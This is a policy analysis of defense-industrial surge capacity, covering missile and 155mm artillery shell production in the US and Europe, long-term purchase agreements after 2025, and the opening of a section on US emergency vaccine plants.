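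Foreign demand supports a broader version of Loidolt's claim, since any government's order can keep a supplier's machines running. Foreign orders helped sustain both Javelin and GMLRS. They also lower the price. According to HigherGov's summary, the Army expected to pay more for each Stinger in 2026 because it had no foreign purchases to combine with its own. But Stinger also shows the risk of relying on foreign orders when they are sporadic, especially when the customer supplies its own parts. Foreign buyers also want their missiles on time, so the orders that keep a line warm in peacetime can compete with the home government's orders in a war. In 2022, Raytheon promised to complete its existing foreign order while it replenished American stocks.

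Loidolt's case against emergency spending is weakened by a comparison that stops in 2024. GAO counted $101 million to expand Stinger production, $78 million for Javelin and $121 million for GMLRS, and warned that some of the projects would take several years to have their full effect. If Javelin production does reach 3,960 a year, money that Congress provided after the invasion will have funded most of the increase. Loidolt accepts that crisis spending may still pay off. PAC-3 MSE also complicates the argument, since the Pentagon says it spent $755 million of emergency funds on investments in that interceptor, far more than GAO lists for any of the other three. The new building was already nearly complete, but some of the later increase in production may owe more to wartime money than the article allows.

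The best-supported conclusion is that an 18-year gap in American Stinger orders caused roughly four years of delay, which fast contracting did little to shorten. It is also fairly safe to say that running at the minimum rate preserved Javelin production but did not make it able to surge. There is much less support for the claim that steady purchases alone produce a surge, because managers of the two programs that grew had also paid for new capacity or second suppliers.

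A government may not need to buy whole missiles to get some of the benefit of a warm line, which could lower the cost. Loidolt recommends letting the Pentagon buy parts with long lead times even when it has no missiles on order that need them. Loidolt also recommends surge clauses in contracts and exercises that pay companies to take part. Some evidence suggests that buying parts early works. One missile program in GAO's review expected the wait for circuit cards and similar parts to grow from 19 months to 34, but kept it at 19 by using advance funds to order some of them early. Stored parts also helped with Stinger, because Raytheon could use the remaining stock of old detectors to keep building missiles while its engineers designed a new detector.

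## Artillery shells in the United States and Europe

The 155mm artillery shell, named for its diameter, is far simpler than any of the four missiles. It is a steel body filled with explosive, with no seeker or rocket motor. According to Breaking Defense's *Army 'hitting stride' with 155mm production* (2025), American output rose from 14,000 a month in early 2022 to 40,000 by late 2024, a larger percentage increase than any of the missiles achieved. The Army had aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025, but Army Times (2026) reports that it was making 36,000 as of March 2026.

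Even the goal was small compared with wartime use. White (2026) reports in *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million* that Ukrainian forces were firing about 8,000 American-supplied shells a day in 2022. At that rate, a year of pre-war American production would last three weeks.

### The production steps and which one limited output

The parts of a complete round come from several factories. One forges and machines the steel body. A second, a "load, assemble and pack" plant, fills the body with explosive and prepares it for shipment. Other factories make the propelling charge that drives the shell out of the gun, the primer that ignites the charge, and the fuze that detonates the shell. As with the missiles, the scarcest part sets the number of usable rounds.

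The scarcest part changed as the Army expanded production. Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding* reports that in May 2024 an Army official told the defense publisher Janes that production of explosives and propellants was still slow to get going. By October 2025, Major General John Reim, who ran ammunition production for all the armed services, named propelling charges. The United States could not make the grade of nitrocellulose they needed, so it imported the material from France, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Canada. In response, the Army brought back an older charge, the M119, which uses a different grade and so does not compete for the same supply. It also opened two plants, in Illinois and Florida.

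Fuzes and primers also needed new contracts, though they drew less attention. An early 2025 briefing on the website of NDIA, the defense industry's trade association, lists planned contracts worth up to $712.5 million for one type of fuze and $140 million for a primer. The Army did not plan to seek bids for parts of its newer propelling charge until fiscal year 2026.

In July 2026, the Pentagon's inspectors named steel bodies as the factor that would keep the Army from reaching 100,000 rounds. Their report is the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). The plant-by-plant figures appear in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026):

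| Plant making steel bodies | Planned monthly output | Output in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

Shell bodies limit how far output can eventually rise, but something else may have limited production in March 2026. The plants were making 46,000 bodies a month, while the Army completed only 36,000 rounds. White reports that the loading plants work faster than the body plants, which makes the gap of 10,000 harder to explain. Some bodies may have failed inspection or gone into stock, or another part may have run short.

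### Government-owned plants and idle lines

Most American ammunition comes from five plants that the Army owns and private companies run. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), Scranton makes shell bodies, Holston in Tennessee makes explosives, Radford in Virginia makes propellants, the Iowa plant makes large and medium ammunition, and Lake City in Missouri makes cartridges for small arms. Scranton is small, with about 285 contract workers in 2022 on a 15-acre site.

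The arrangement lets the government keep capacity that companies would not maintain on their own because demand for ammunition varies so widely. GAO's *Army Ammunition* (2022) explains that each operator usually has one contract for running the plant and another for supplying ammunition. At four of the five plants, the Army pays nothing directly under the operating contract. The operator maintains the site at its own expense and recovers the money through the price of what it sells. When orders fall, each shell therefore carries a larger share of the upkeep cost, as in the break-even formula.

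From 2017 the Army paid for maintenance and operations at its Radford plant directly, much like a standby fee, instead of leaving the operator to add those costs to all its prices. Army auditors found that this cost the government an extra $15.7 million in 2019, because the plant's other customers were no longer paying their share. In 2022 the Army put most of the costs back into product prices. A fee for keeping a plant ready can subsidize its commercial sales unless the contract divides the costs fairly.

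Commercial work benefits the Army by keeping skilled people employed and helping preserve the ability to surge, but it does not give operators enough reason to modernize. Companies at four of the five plants told GAO that they could not earn back an investment before their contracts ended. The Army had offered contracts of up to 25 years to encourage investment, without success, and still pays for most modernization.

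The Army can also stop a plant and preserve it, which it calls layaway. Layaway resembles the smart shutdown described earlier. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) reports that Scranton's contract allows the operator to manage the site through either active production or "layaway maintenance".

How well idle plants restart depends on their upkeep. After the Second World War, the Army left its munitions plants for five years with almost no maintenance money. When the Korean War began, refurbishing and reactivating them cost more than $600 million and took nearly two years (Haraburda, 2017, *Conventional Munitions Industrial Base*). Reactivation went better during the Vietnam War. About half of the Army's 25 plants were running in 1965, and all but one in 1968. One explosives plant restarted in three months and reached full production in eight,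 while a similar restart in 1950 took eight months and reached full production after 20.

The United States had 86 ammunition plants in 1945, and the Army closed or sold most of them over the following decades. It closed a plant at Parsons, Kansas, in 2009. The Army later put $36 million toward a new shell-loading line in the same town, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*.

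The surviving plants' production rate had little relation to what a war would require. The 14,000 shells they made each month before the war were just enough to cover what the Army and Marine Corps typically fired in training, according to Breaking Defense. Training may not fully explain the rate, since the inspectors counted about 111,000 rounds used for training and testing over the past four years, or only about 2,300 a month. The services may have cut back on training to save shells for Ukraine.

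### Targets, spending and actual output

The Pentagon had been aiming for 85,000 shells a month by 2028, according to The Western Journal's *U.S. Army Can't Keep Up with Munitions Production*, which cites Defense News. In September 2023, before it had reached that rate, its acquisition chief, Bill LaPlante, raised the goal to 100,000 a month in 2025. LaPlante said production had doubled in six months, would double again by spring 2024 and would nearly double once more a year later, C4ISRNET reported. The two predicted increases did not happen on time.

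| Date | Output per month | Goal at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,000 to 14,500 | None for a large expansion |
| 2023 | About 28,000 | 85,000 by 2028, then 100,000 in 2025 |
| February 2024 | About 28,000 | 75,000 by April 2025 and 100,000 by October 2025 |
| Late 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000 by late 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by mid-2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | 100,000, with no firm date |

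The higher pre-war figure comes from Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025), and the 2023 output from Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. The two February 2024 targets come from United24 Media. An Army spokesman later moved the final goal to mid-2026 and told reporters to "think spring" (Minadeo, 2025, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*). The apparent fall from 40,000 to 36,000 shells a month may be real, or the Army and the inspectors may count differently. The inspectors' figure for March 2026 is the latest firm count. If that rate held all year, the Army would make 432,000 shells in 2026, less than half the million it had forecast.

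Shell production was well funded compared with the missile programs. Vandiver (2026) reports that the Army spent $4.5 billion on producing 155mm shells between February 2022 and September 2025. Reim put congressional funding for ammunition at $5.5 billion over three years and estimated that 95 percent of it was for 155mm ammunition. Mortar shells and tank rounds received far less investment.

### Why the 100,000 goal slipped

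The largest failure was the new plant at Mesquite. The Army ordered it in late 2022 from General Dynamics, which already ran the Scranton plant. It was meant to make 30,000 shell bodies a month. The company proposed buying machines built for an older shell, the M107, and adapting them to the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. Army officials agreed because the machines were already available, and they expected adapting them to be faster than ordering new ones. According to the inspectors, the officials called the project "high-risk, high-reward".

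General Dynamics missed its first milestones within seven months. The plant opened in May 2024, but by March 2026 the Army had spent $469 million on it and the plant had not made one shell body that met the specification. The Army ordered work to stop in August 2025 and kept the order in place until the end of April 2026. According to Altman, Bloomberg reported in June that General Dynamics would invest $200 million of its own money and replace the equipment from its Turkish partner, Repkon.

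The Army issued the work as an order under the existing Scranton contract without inviting other companies to compete. Officials at Scranton told the inspectors they had problems with the same company's maintenance and timeliness, but the Army's contracting command replied that nobody had raised concerns with it and that senior officials had approved the plan. Competition might have produced a safer proposal, but any bidder would have faced long waits for specialized machinery, much of it foreign. Reim described the same difficulty at several new plants.

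Even if Mesquite had reached full output on time, the four plants would have made only 76,000 shell bodies in March 2026. Scranton was 20,000 a month behind because of trouble upgrading its equipment, and Ingersoll was 5,000 behind. An Army spokesman had earlier blamed the delay on supply chains and raw materials, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*.

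The Army's revised plan adds up to 100,000 shell bodies a month. The Army expected Scranton, Wilkes-Barre and Ingersoll to make 71,000 a month by September 2026. It now wants 20,000 from Mesquite and another 9,000 from suppliers that should be available by December 2028. The inspectors were unconvinced because Mesquite had not yet made a usable part. Brent Ingraham, the Army's acquisition chief, has said the Army does not plan to put more money into the Mesquite line, which will focus on foreign customers. The plan gives no reason to expect the full 100,000 before the end of 2028.

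Altman is more optimistic, reporting that the Army expects to pass its goal by the end of 2027. That forecast is based on the capacity of the loading plants, which the Army says will be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by then. With only 71,000 shell bodies a month to fill, about half of that capacity would go unused.

The loading figure is itself ambitious. A new plant at Camden, Arkansas, should eventually load 50,000 shells a month, according to the U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*, and the one at Parsons should load 12,000. Iowa would have to load the other 78,000. But the Army broke ground on Iowa's replacement line only in July 2026, according to *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa* (Chambers, 2026). *Army kickstarts plans for huge artillery ammo factory in Iowa* (Demarest, 2025) gives that line's capacity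 as just over 36,000 shells a month and its likely construction time as four years.

The $635 million Iowa project addresses a weakness of the old factories. Reim called them "one-trick ponies" that are very inefficient unless they run at full scale, which makes them expensive to keep warm. The Army wants the new complex to run economically at both its peak and minimum sustaining rates (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). If the design works, the Army could afford to keep much more unused capacity between wars. Mesquite was also meant to be flexible, with lines that could switch between calibers, so the Army has reason to test the new design before relying on it.

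### The Army Science Board's study

In 2023 the Army Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Army, studied how far the munitions industry could surge. It found that the Army had cut munitions spending on the assumption that industry could raise output when a war came. Planners who believe this can buy fewer shells without appearing to weaken the country. But with fewer orders, manufacturers keep fewer workers, machines and suppliers, so each cut leaves industry less able to raise output.

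The board also found that no single authority set minimum sustaining rates. One office could reduce an order to save money while another relied on the same plant in its war plans. Inside Defense quotes the board as saying that the state of the industry had been "obscured for years by faulty planning assumptions, peacetime requirements, and complex chains of authority".

GAO also found in 2022 that two of the main Army ammunition offices still divided responsibility under a 2004 agreement, although their roles had often changed. At one plant, poor coordination had led the Army to buy a $2.8 million machine that could not do its job. According to *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026), GAO reported in November 2026 that the Pentagon still had no overall plan connecting munitions production and funding to the services' needs. By then, the Pentagon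 had spent billions of dollars on new capacity without deciding how much of it to keep.

### Europe's promise of a million shells

European governments relied more on companies, some of them partly state-owned, that expand when customers place orders. On March 20, 2023, the European Union's member states promised Ukraine one million artillery rounds within twelve months. They set aside €1 billion to repay governments that gave shells from their own stocks and another €1 billion for joint purchases. They also planned to enlarge Europe's factories.

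EU countries promised Ukraine a million artillery shells by March 2024 and delivered about half on time. That January, Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, expected deliveries to reach 524,000 by the deadline. By November 2024, they had passed 980,000, and the EU expected to reach a million by the end of the year, about nine months late.

These deliveries are a poor measure of how fast production rose, because many of the shells came from existing stocks. Borrell said in late 2023 that European companies were also exporting about 40 percent of their production to countries outside the EU. The European Commission announced that annual capacity had reached one million shells in January 2024 and aimed for two million by the end of 2025. Journalists working with Radio Free Europe reported that the real figure for 2024 was far lower. Capacity is what a factory could make with enough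 workers, powder and orders, so neither estimate measures what Europe actually produced.

### What the two EU laws pay for

The Act in Support of Ammunition Production, which the EU adopted in July 2023, provided €500 million for factories that make ammunition, missiles and their ingredients. It pays part of the cost of expanding or modernizing a plant. It can also fund reserved surge capacity, in line with the production volumes that customers have ordered or planned. A company could therefore use a grant to prepare for expected orders, but the act does not offer a yearly fee for keeping the extra line ready after those orders end, although the EU pays vaccine makers such a fee.

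The European Commission announced 31 grants in March 2024. About €248 million went to propellant powder, €124 million to explosives, €90 million to shells, €50 million to missiles and €2 million to testing. Powder and explosives received nearly three-quarters of the money because the Commission considered them the main bottleneck. These categories do not separate reserved capacity from ordinary expansion, so the totals do not show how much, if any, of the money the EU spent on reserved capacity.

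The European Defence Industry Programme, which became law in December 2025, extends this kind of support to defense products in general. Its budget is €1.5 billion through 2027, including €300 million for Ukraine's defense industry. In its defense industrial strategy of March 2024, the Commission had promoted "ever-warm" factories, kept ready to raise output at short notice. The programme can support reserved surge capacity but has no separate budget for it. Like the ammunition act, it mainly helps companies pay to create capacity and does not settle who will pay to keep it once demand falls.

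The Commission had also wanted the power to make companies put urgent ammunition orders first, but member states removed this from the 2023 act. Under the act, the EU could subsidize a factory but could not require it to fill Ukraine's order before an export customer's.

### Public plants in reserve or private plants with firm orders

The American record offers some support for keeping public plants. Output had doubled by September 2023, before Mesquite or any of the new loading plants opened, so the early increase must have come mainly from existing sites. A government that owns a plant can also keep it through years when no company would. But ownership does not guarantee investment. Scranton, the only government-owned plant among the four that make shell bodies, was at 43 percent of its target in March 2026. Of the other three, Wilkes-Barre had met its target, Ingersoll was at two-thirds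 and Mesquite was at zero.

Private expansion can be quick when a company trusts its customer. The German manufacturer Rheinmetall broke ground on a shell plant at Unterlüß in February 2024 and opened it 18 months later. In between, the German government signed a purchasing agreement with the company worth up to €8.5 billion. Rheinmetall planned to make 350,000 shells a year there by 2027, about the rate the Army had wanted from Mesquite. But the opening date alone is weak evidence of quick expansion, since Mesquite also opened about 18 months after its contract.

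Companies delay expansion when they don't trust governments to keep buying. LaPlante said in 2023 that industry in one close ally would not enlarge its factories because it did not believe its government would keep buying for long enough. Firm orders solve this problem while they last. To preserve the plant afterwards, a government must either buy shells it may not need or pay for idle capacity.

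Public plants in good repair can provide the first increase in shell production while companies build new plants, and orders can then pay for the larger expansion. The United States had public plants but had not maintained them well enough. Europe began using orders to fund expansion only after the war had started.

### Whether shells were easier to surge than missiles

Shells were easier to surge at first. American output nearly tripled by late 2024, a larger rise than even that of PAC-3 MSE, which had a pre-war factory expansion. The comparison somewhat overstates how easily shell production grew, because shells received far more money than any of the missiles and started from a rate the Army had set for peacetime.

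A buyer also has more ways to work around a shortage when the product is simple. For artillery shells, the Army could bring back an old propelling charge, import nitrocellulose from four countries and buy shell bodies in Canada. Raytheon had no similar alternatives for the Stinger missile's seeker.

The simplicity of artillery shells helped the Army use the capacity it already had, but it did much less to shorten the time needed to build new factories. Forging a steel body to an exact specification still requires specialized machines and a working process, and the Mesquite factory had neither after more than three years.

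## Long purchase agreements for munitions since 2025

The newest American munitions policy relies on companies to enlarge their factories if they trust the Pentagon to keep buying. Since January 2026, the Pentagon has signed framework agreements of up to seven years with missile makers. The Pentagon states how many missiles it expects to buy, and the company agrees to build the capacity to make them. For these missiles, the agreements partly replace the older practice of ordering just enough to keep a production line warm.

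In *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, CSIS, which also published *Industrial Mobilization*, describes these framework agreements as demand signals. They are not orders, so Congress still has to appropriate money, the Pentagon has to sign a contract and the company has to build the missiles it promised.

### The PAC-3 MSE agreement

The first agreement covered PAC-3 MSE, the Patriot interceptor whose output had more than doubled by 2024. Lockheed Martin delivered a record 620 in 2025. On January 6, 2026, it agreed to raise its capacity to about 2,000 a year over seven years (Lockheed Martin, 2026), and it aims to reach that rate by the end of 2030.

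Lockheed pays for the new buildings and machines. According to RTTNews' *Department Of War, Lockheed Martin Ink New Agreement*, one of the Pentagon's aims was to spend less upfront on production facilities. After 2022, the Pentagon had used emergency funds to expand production of this interceptor.

In return, Lockheed secured considerable financial protection. Chomsky's *Lockheed Martin CEO Jim Taiclet outlines how new U.S. Department of War* reports the terms Taiclet described at a briefing on the day of the signing. The government agreed to negotiate advance payments so that the expansion would be "cash neutral, year by year", meaning it should never leave Lockheed short of cash. Prices will rise with an inflation index. If the government changes the plan, it will reimburse Lockheed proportionately for one-off spending not yet recovered through sales. Officials on both sides called the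 cash and inflation terms key to the deal, according to Defense Daily's *New PAC-3 Agreement Possible With Guaranteed Cash Flows And Inflation Markers*.

The exact reimbursement formula is not public, but a simple example shows how such a clause could work. Suppose a company spends $700 million on a plant and expects to recover the money evenly over seven years of orders. If the government cancels after three years, the company has recovered $300 million and can claim the other $400 million. If the government instead halves its orders for the last four years, the company recovers another $200 million through sales and claims the remaining $200 million.

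Under these terms, Lockheed nominally finances the factory, while the government supplies much of the cash and bears most of the risk that demand will fall. Lockheed still bears the risk of building late or over budget. The expansion does not seem to be straining Lockheed's finances so far. In October 2026, the company raised its forecast of free cash flow for the year by about $800 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Lockheed lifts annual forecast as missile, jet production ramps up* (2026).

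The first contract under the agreement, worth $4.7 billion, came in April and covered one year. In July the government added as much as $53.86 billion, for a total of $58.62 billion over seven years (Lockheed Martin, 2026). Both awards were undefinitized, like the Stinger order of 2022. Lockheed Martin expects employment at its assembly plant in Camden, Arkansas, to grow from 1,200 to about 1,850.

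### Multiyear and large-lot procurement

Congress normally funds missiles one year at a time, and the Pentagon signs a separate contract for each year's batch, or lot. Two legal tools allow exceptions.

A multiyear procurement contract covers several years of lots. Congress has to authorize it for each program and still approves the funding every year. If the government stops early, it owes the company a cancellation charge. Large-lot procurement means ordering an unusually big batch so the manufacturer and its suppliers can buy materials in bulk. Both tools save money, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) argued that their main benefit is strategic because they give industry the stability it needs to expand.

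The fiscal year 2026 appropriations act authorized multiyear procurement for eight munitions, including PAC-3 MSE. CSIS calls this the legal basis for the framework agreements.

A multiyear contract does little by itself to shorten the wait for a missile. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* divides the wait for the JASSM, a long-range air-launched cruise missile, into three parts. The Pentagon expects to take six months to put its fiscal 2027 order on contract. The first missile arrives 36 months after that, and the last one 11 months later, for a total of 53 months. Multiyear procurement mainly reduces the first six months. It can shorten the other 47 only if companies use the assurance of future orders to buy parts early and install more machines.

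### The 2026 war with Iran

The agreements were new when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Park estimates that American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and more than 1,100 JASSMs in the 39-day campaign. They also drew heavily on their Patriot interceptors and on THAAD, a larger interceptor for ballistic missiles. The size of the inventories is secret, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has objected to calling them depleted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*. But he has also said that replacing some weapons will take years.

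The Tomahawk and the JASSM are a better test of steady buying than the four missiles Loidolt compared. American forces used roughly equal numbers of both in the same weeks. The Air Force had bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, and Park expects that stock to recover within about a year. The Pentagon had bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year, and Park does not expect it to replace the ones it fired until late 2030. Mark Cancian, who led the *Industrial Mobilization* study, likewise said in Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026) that the missiles that will take four or five years to replace are the ones the military had not been buying in large numbers.

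The JASSM line was already running at its maximum rate when the war began. Its quick recovery therefore supports placing large, regular orders, but it provides little evidence of how well a line at its minimum rate would respond.

The war made the Pentagon's requests for fiscal year 2027 look urgent, and they were enormous:

| Missile | Annual output in spring 2026 | Capacity target | Requested, fiscal 2026 | Requested, fiscal 2027 | Park's date for replacing Iran war use |
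|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | About 650 | 2,000 | 341 | 3,203 | After May 2029 |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 | 37 | 857 | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | Under 200 | Over 1,000 | 57 | 1,049 | Late 2030 |

About half of PAC-3 MSE deliveries go to other countries. At the spring 2026 rate, the American share would take almost ten years to fill an order of 3,203, compared with a little over three years at 2,000 a year with the same split. An order of this size works much like a large-lot purchase because it gives the company several years of business in one budget.

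CSIS found that 2,936 of the 3,203 interceptors in that order, or 92 percent, relied on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by simple majority. In August 2026 the bill's prospects were unclear. Without it, the regular budget would buy 267 interceptors, fewer than the Pentagon had requested the year before. CNAS's *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget* calls even the full request insufficient for the military's needs, though necessary.

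### Announced targets and actual deliveries

Lockheed says that it increased PAC-3 MSE output by more than 60 percent in the two years to 2025, or about 26 percent a year. To go from 620 interceptors in 2025 to 2,000 in 2030, it would have to keep up that pace for five more years. Each year's growth would require more additional motors, seekers and trained workers than the last, because a 26 percent increase is about 160 interceptors in 2026 but more than 400 in 2030.

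Lockheed has published no count of deliveries for 2026. In the spring, Park put output at around 650 a year, barely above the 2025 figure. Sales in the company's missile division rose 19 percent year over year in the second quarter and 24 percent in the third, which the company attributed largely to PAC-3 and THAAD. But sales are a poor guide to deliveries because Lockheed records them as it incurs costs on a contract, according to its second-quarter filing (Lockheed Martin, 2026). Spending now on parts and workers for missiles to be finished in 2028 would therefore raise current sales.

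The official capacity figures are also hard to interpret. Park, drawing on the Pentagon's budget forms, gives 2,000 a year as the maximum rate with existing tooling, but Lockheed says it needs until the end of 2030 to reach that rate. The form's definition includes tooling planned in earlier budgets, so some of it may not be in place yet. The program office may also have entered the target as current capacity. Cancian and colleagues found errors in the same forms, so neither explanation would be surprising.

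Independent estimates of the rebuilding time are fairly similar. *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026), from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), estimates that even with full funding, the Pentagon would need 3.5 to 6 years to build the stocks of PAC-3, THAAD, Tomahawk and JASSM that its defense strategy calls for. Park's estimates are for the easier goal of returning to pre-war levels. CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* found that several important munitions still take more than three years to deliver.

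By Park's dates, the United States will have replaced much of what it fired at Iran before the enlarged PAC-3 plant reaches its full production rate. The new capacity will mostly build stocks above the pre-war level, supply allies and prepare for a later war.

### Whether certain demand leads firms to invest

Companies have invested in the expansion. CSIS found that the publicly traded firms with framework agreements reported 31 percent more capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, although that figure includes the civilian businesses of Boeing, RTX and Honeywell. Lockheed plans to spend $8 billion to $9 billion on more than 20 American sites through 2030. Scanlon (2026), in *Lockheed invests $300M in Texas plant to feed missile surge*, reports that the company is investing $300 million in one of those sites, a plant in Grand Prairie, Texas, that supports all its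 missile programs. L3Harris, which makes rocket motors, has pledged more than $1 billion for a site in Virginia.

It is less clear how much of this the agreements caused. Lockheed signed its agreement before the Iran war, but most of the spending has come since, and any missile maker would have expected large orders after a war that used so many missiles. Lockheed also enlarged its PAC-3 factory between 2019 and 2022 without a seven-year promise, though it was then planning for 500 interceptors a year. Building for 2,000 without that promise would be a far bigger risk, because its main customer had bought an average of 225 a year over the past decade.

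On Lockheed's second-quarter call, executives said that even after a change of government they would invest only under contracts that protect their return, according to StatementDog's *洛克希德·馬丁 (LMT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary that relies on machine translation. The summary also reports that Lockheed lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast to between $2 billion and $2.4 billion, partly because it was leasing some facilities before buying them, but kept the total for the whole program unchanged. If the summary is accurate, the Pentagon may find it difficult to return to cheaper terms, since one of its largest suppliers now treats such protection as a condition of expanding.

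Long contracts also have support outside the companies that benefit from them. In *Out of Ammo*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026) recommend multiyear contracts for high-priority munitions, air defense systems and spare parts so that vendors can plan their workforce and investment. But they do not think advanced missiles can arrive fast enough to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan in the next two years, and would focus first on cheap drones and missiles.

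### Suppliers below the main contractor

A purchase commitment to Lockheed does not automatically extend to its suppliers. Each PAC-3 interceptor needs a seeker from Boeing and several motors from L3Harris, and the scarcest part will limit output, as it did with Javelin.

The Pentagon has also signed agreements with the larger suppliers. In July 2026 it made a seven-year agreement with L3Harris covering the PAC-3's main rocket motor and the small motors that steer the interceptor (Prokerala, 2026, *US strikes deals to boost missile output*). L3Harris then received a $4.7 billion contract in September (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*). In October, Lockheed gave Boeing a $14.7 billion contract to triple its output of seekers (Singsit, 2026, *Boeing nets $14.7bn contract to triple PAC-3 MSE seeker output*). The Pentagon has reached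 agreements related to the PAC-3 and THAAD interceptors with Northrop Grumman (Singsit, 2026, *US DoW signs deals for PAC-3, THAAD interceptor production*) and General Dynamics (Giangreco, 2026, *Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics get framework deals to surge Patriot, THAAD production*).

This is a substantial improvement on the Javelin program, but all of these suppliers are large companies. The many smaller firms that supply the rocket motor makers depend on L3Harris and its few competitors to pass the assurance on to them. L3Harris also makes the booster for THAAD, and the Pentagon wants to quadruple THAAD output in the same years. The two programs will compete for L3Harris's engineers, test stands and raw materials unless it expands enough for both.

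Lockheed's plan could make some small suppliers more cautious. Taiclet said the company would replace its weaker suppliers or add second and third sources alongside them. Extra sources protect Lockheed if one supplier fails, but a small firm that expects to share its orders with two rivals has less reason to buy a new machine. New entrants may make up for this if they already have suitable factories. Stone (2026) reports in *Lockheed Martin gets first batch of Patriot interceptor parts from General Motors* that General Motors shipped its first Patriot parts to Lockheed after only 22 days. Sustaining production at the full rate will be harder than shipping a first batch.

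### Annual budgets

Congress still has to fund the agreements every year, and a future Congress could decline. Lockheed told investors in its second-quarter filing that there is no assurance Congress will enact the 2027 budget as proposed, or that production capacity will grow as fast as the company and its customers expect. Doshi and colleagues warn that one-off money like that approved in 2025 could disappear unless it becomes part of the regular budget. They also report criticism that the Pentagon consulted Congress too little before changing how it buys weapons, which may have made the committees that control funding less willing to grant long commitments.

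The reimbursement clause and the multiyear authority both make it expensive for the government to walk away from the agreements. But the clause protects Lockheed's investment and does not keep the line running. If orders collapsed in 2029, the company would get its money back, but its workers would leave and its suppliers would turn to other business. The government would also owe the reimbursement just after Congress had decided to spend less on missiles.

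### What happens when the stocks are full

The enlarged plants may be much bigger than peacetime demand can support. Over the past decade the United States bought an average of 225 Patriot interceptors a year, and allies have ordered nearly 1,900 of the MSE version since 2020, or roughly 300 a year. If demand returned to those levels, orders would use little more than a quarter of the capacity of a plant that can make 2,000 a year.

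A larger plant also has a higher minimum sustaining rate. If an expansion doubled the fixed costs of the invented plant in the break-even example, its minimum would rise from 300 units a year to 600. With demand at 180 units, the payment needed to keep it solvent would rise from $4.8 million a year to $16.8 million.

Lockheed expects to reach its full rate at the end of 2030, and a seven-year agreement that began in 2026 runs to about the end of 2032, which leaves roughly two years of full production. The terms Taiclet described cover building the plant and buying its output, but include no fee for keeping the plant ready afterwards.

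Demand seems likely to stay well above its old level, because seventeen other countries use Patriot, several of them fired many interceptors in 2026, and the Pentagon wants larger stocks than it had before the war. Orders of 1,000 a year would be nearly double the earlier combined average and would use half of the plant's capacity. However, Lockheed has announced a new Patriot interceptor that it expects to cost less than half as much as the MSE. If it works, it could take orders from the MSE line just as that line reaches full size. But the new interceptor might use some of the same machines and workers, and much of the investment would then keep its value.

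The Pentagon could reduce the eventual cost by deciding now which parts of the expansion it wants to keep after 2032. Test equipment and motor production, which limited output of several missiles after 2022, would be more useful to preserve than final assembly space.

### Britain's "always on" policy

Britain has announced a similar aim, with much more emphasis on lasting capacity. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for an "always on" munitions industry that keeps producing in peacetime and can expand quickly in a war. The government promised £1.5 billion for this, including for at least six new factories to make munitions and energetics (the explosives and propellants inside them), as part of £6 billion it plans to spend on munitions during the current Parliament. It also promised up to 7,000 long-range weapons built in Britain.

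In November 2025 the government identified 13 possible sites and said construction of the first factory would begin in 2026. None of the six planned factories was operating then.

The £1.5 billion is modest for six factories. An equal split gives each £250 million, or about $330 million, roughly half of what the US Army is spending on its new ammunition complex in Iowa. Private companies may add their own money, and some of the British plants may be small. An always-on plant needs orders or a fee every year after it opens, but the government's £6 billion covers only the current Parliament.

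## The three American vaccine plants built for emergencies

The United States has tried building emergency vaccine factories without a reliable budget to run them afterwards. In the 2009 flu pandemic, manufacturers made and tested a vaccine, but it became widely available only after the virus had spread through the population. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) concluded that the country needed faster ways to produce vaccines, and in 2012 it created three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. When the next pandemic came in 2020, one center had left the program and the other two were not ready to make vaccine reliably on a national scale.

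One center was Bayview, a Baltimore plant owned by Emergent BioSolutions, a maker of anthrax and smallpox vaccines. Another was at Texas A&M University. The third was a flu vaccine plant in Holly Springs, North Carolina, which later passed to CSL Seqirus. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) oversaw all three. BARDA is the HHS office that pays for vaccines and drugs against public health emergencies.

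### What the contracts covered

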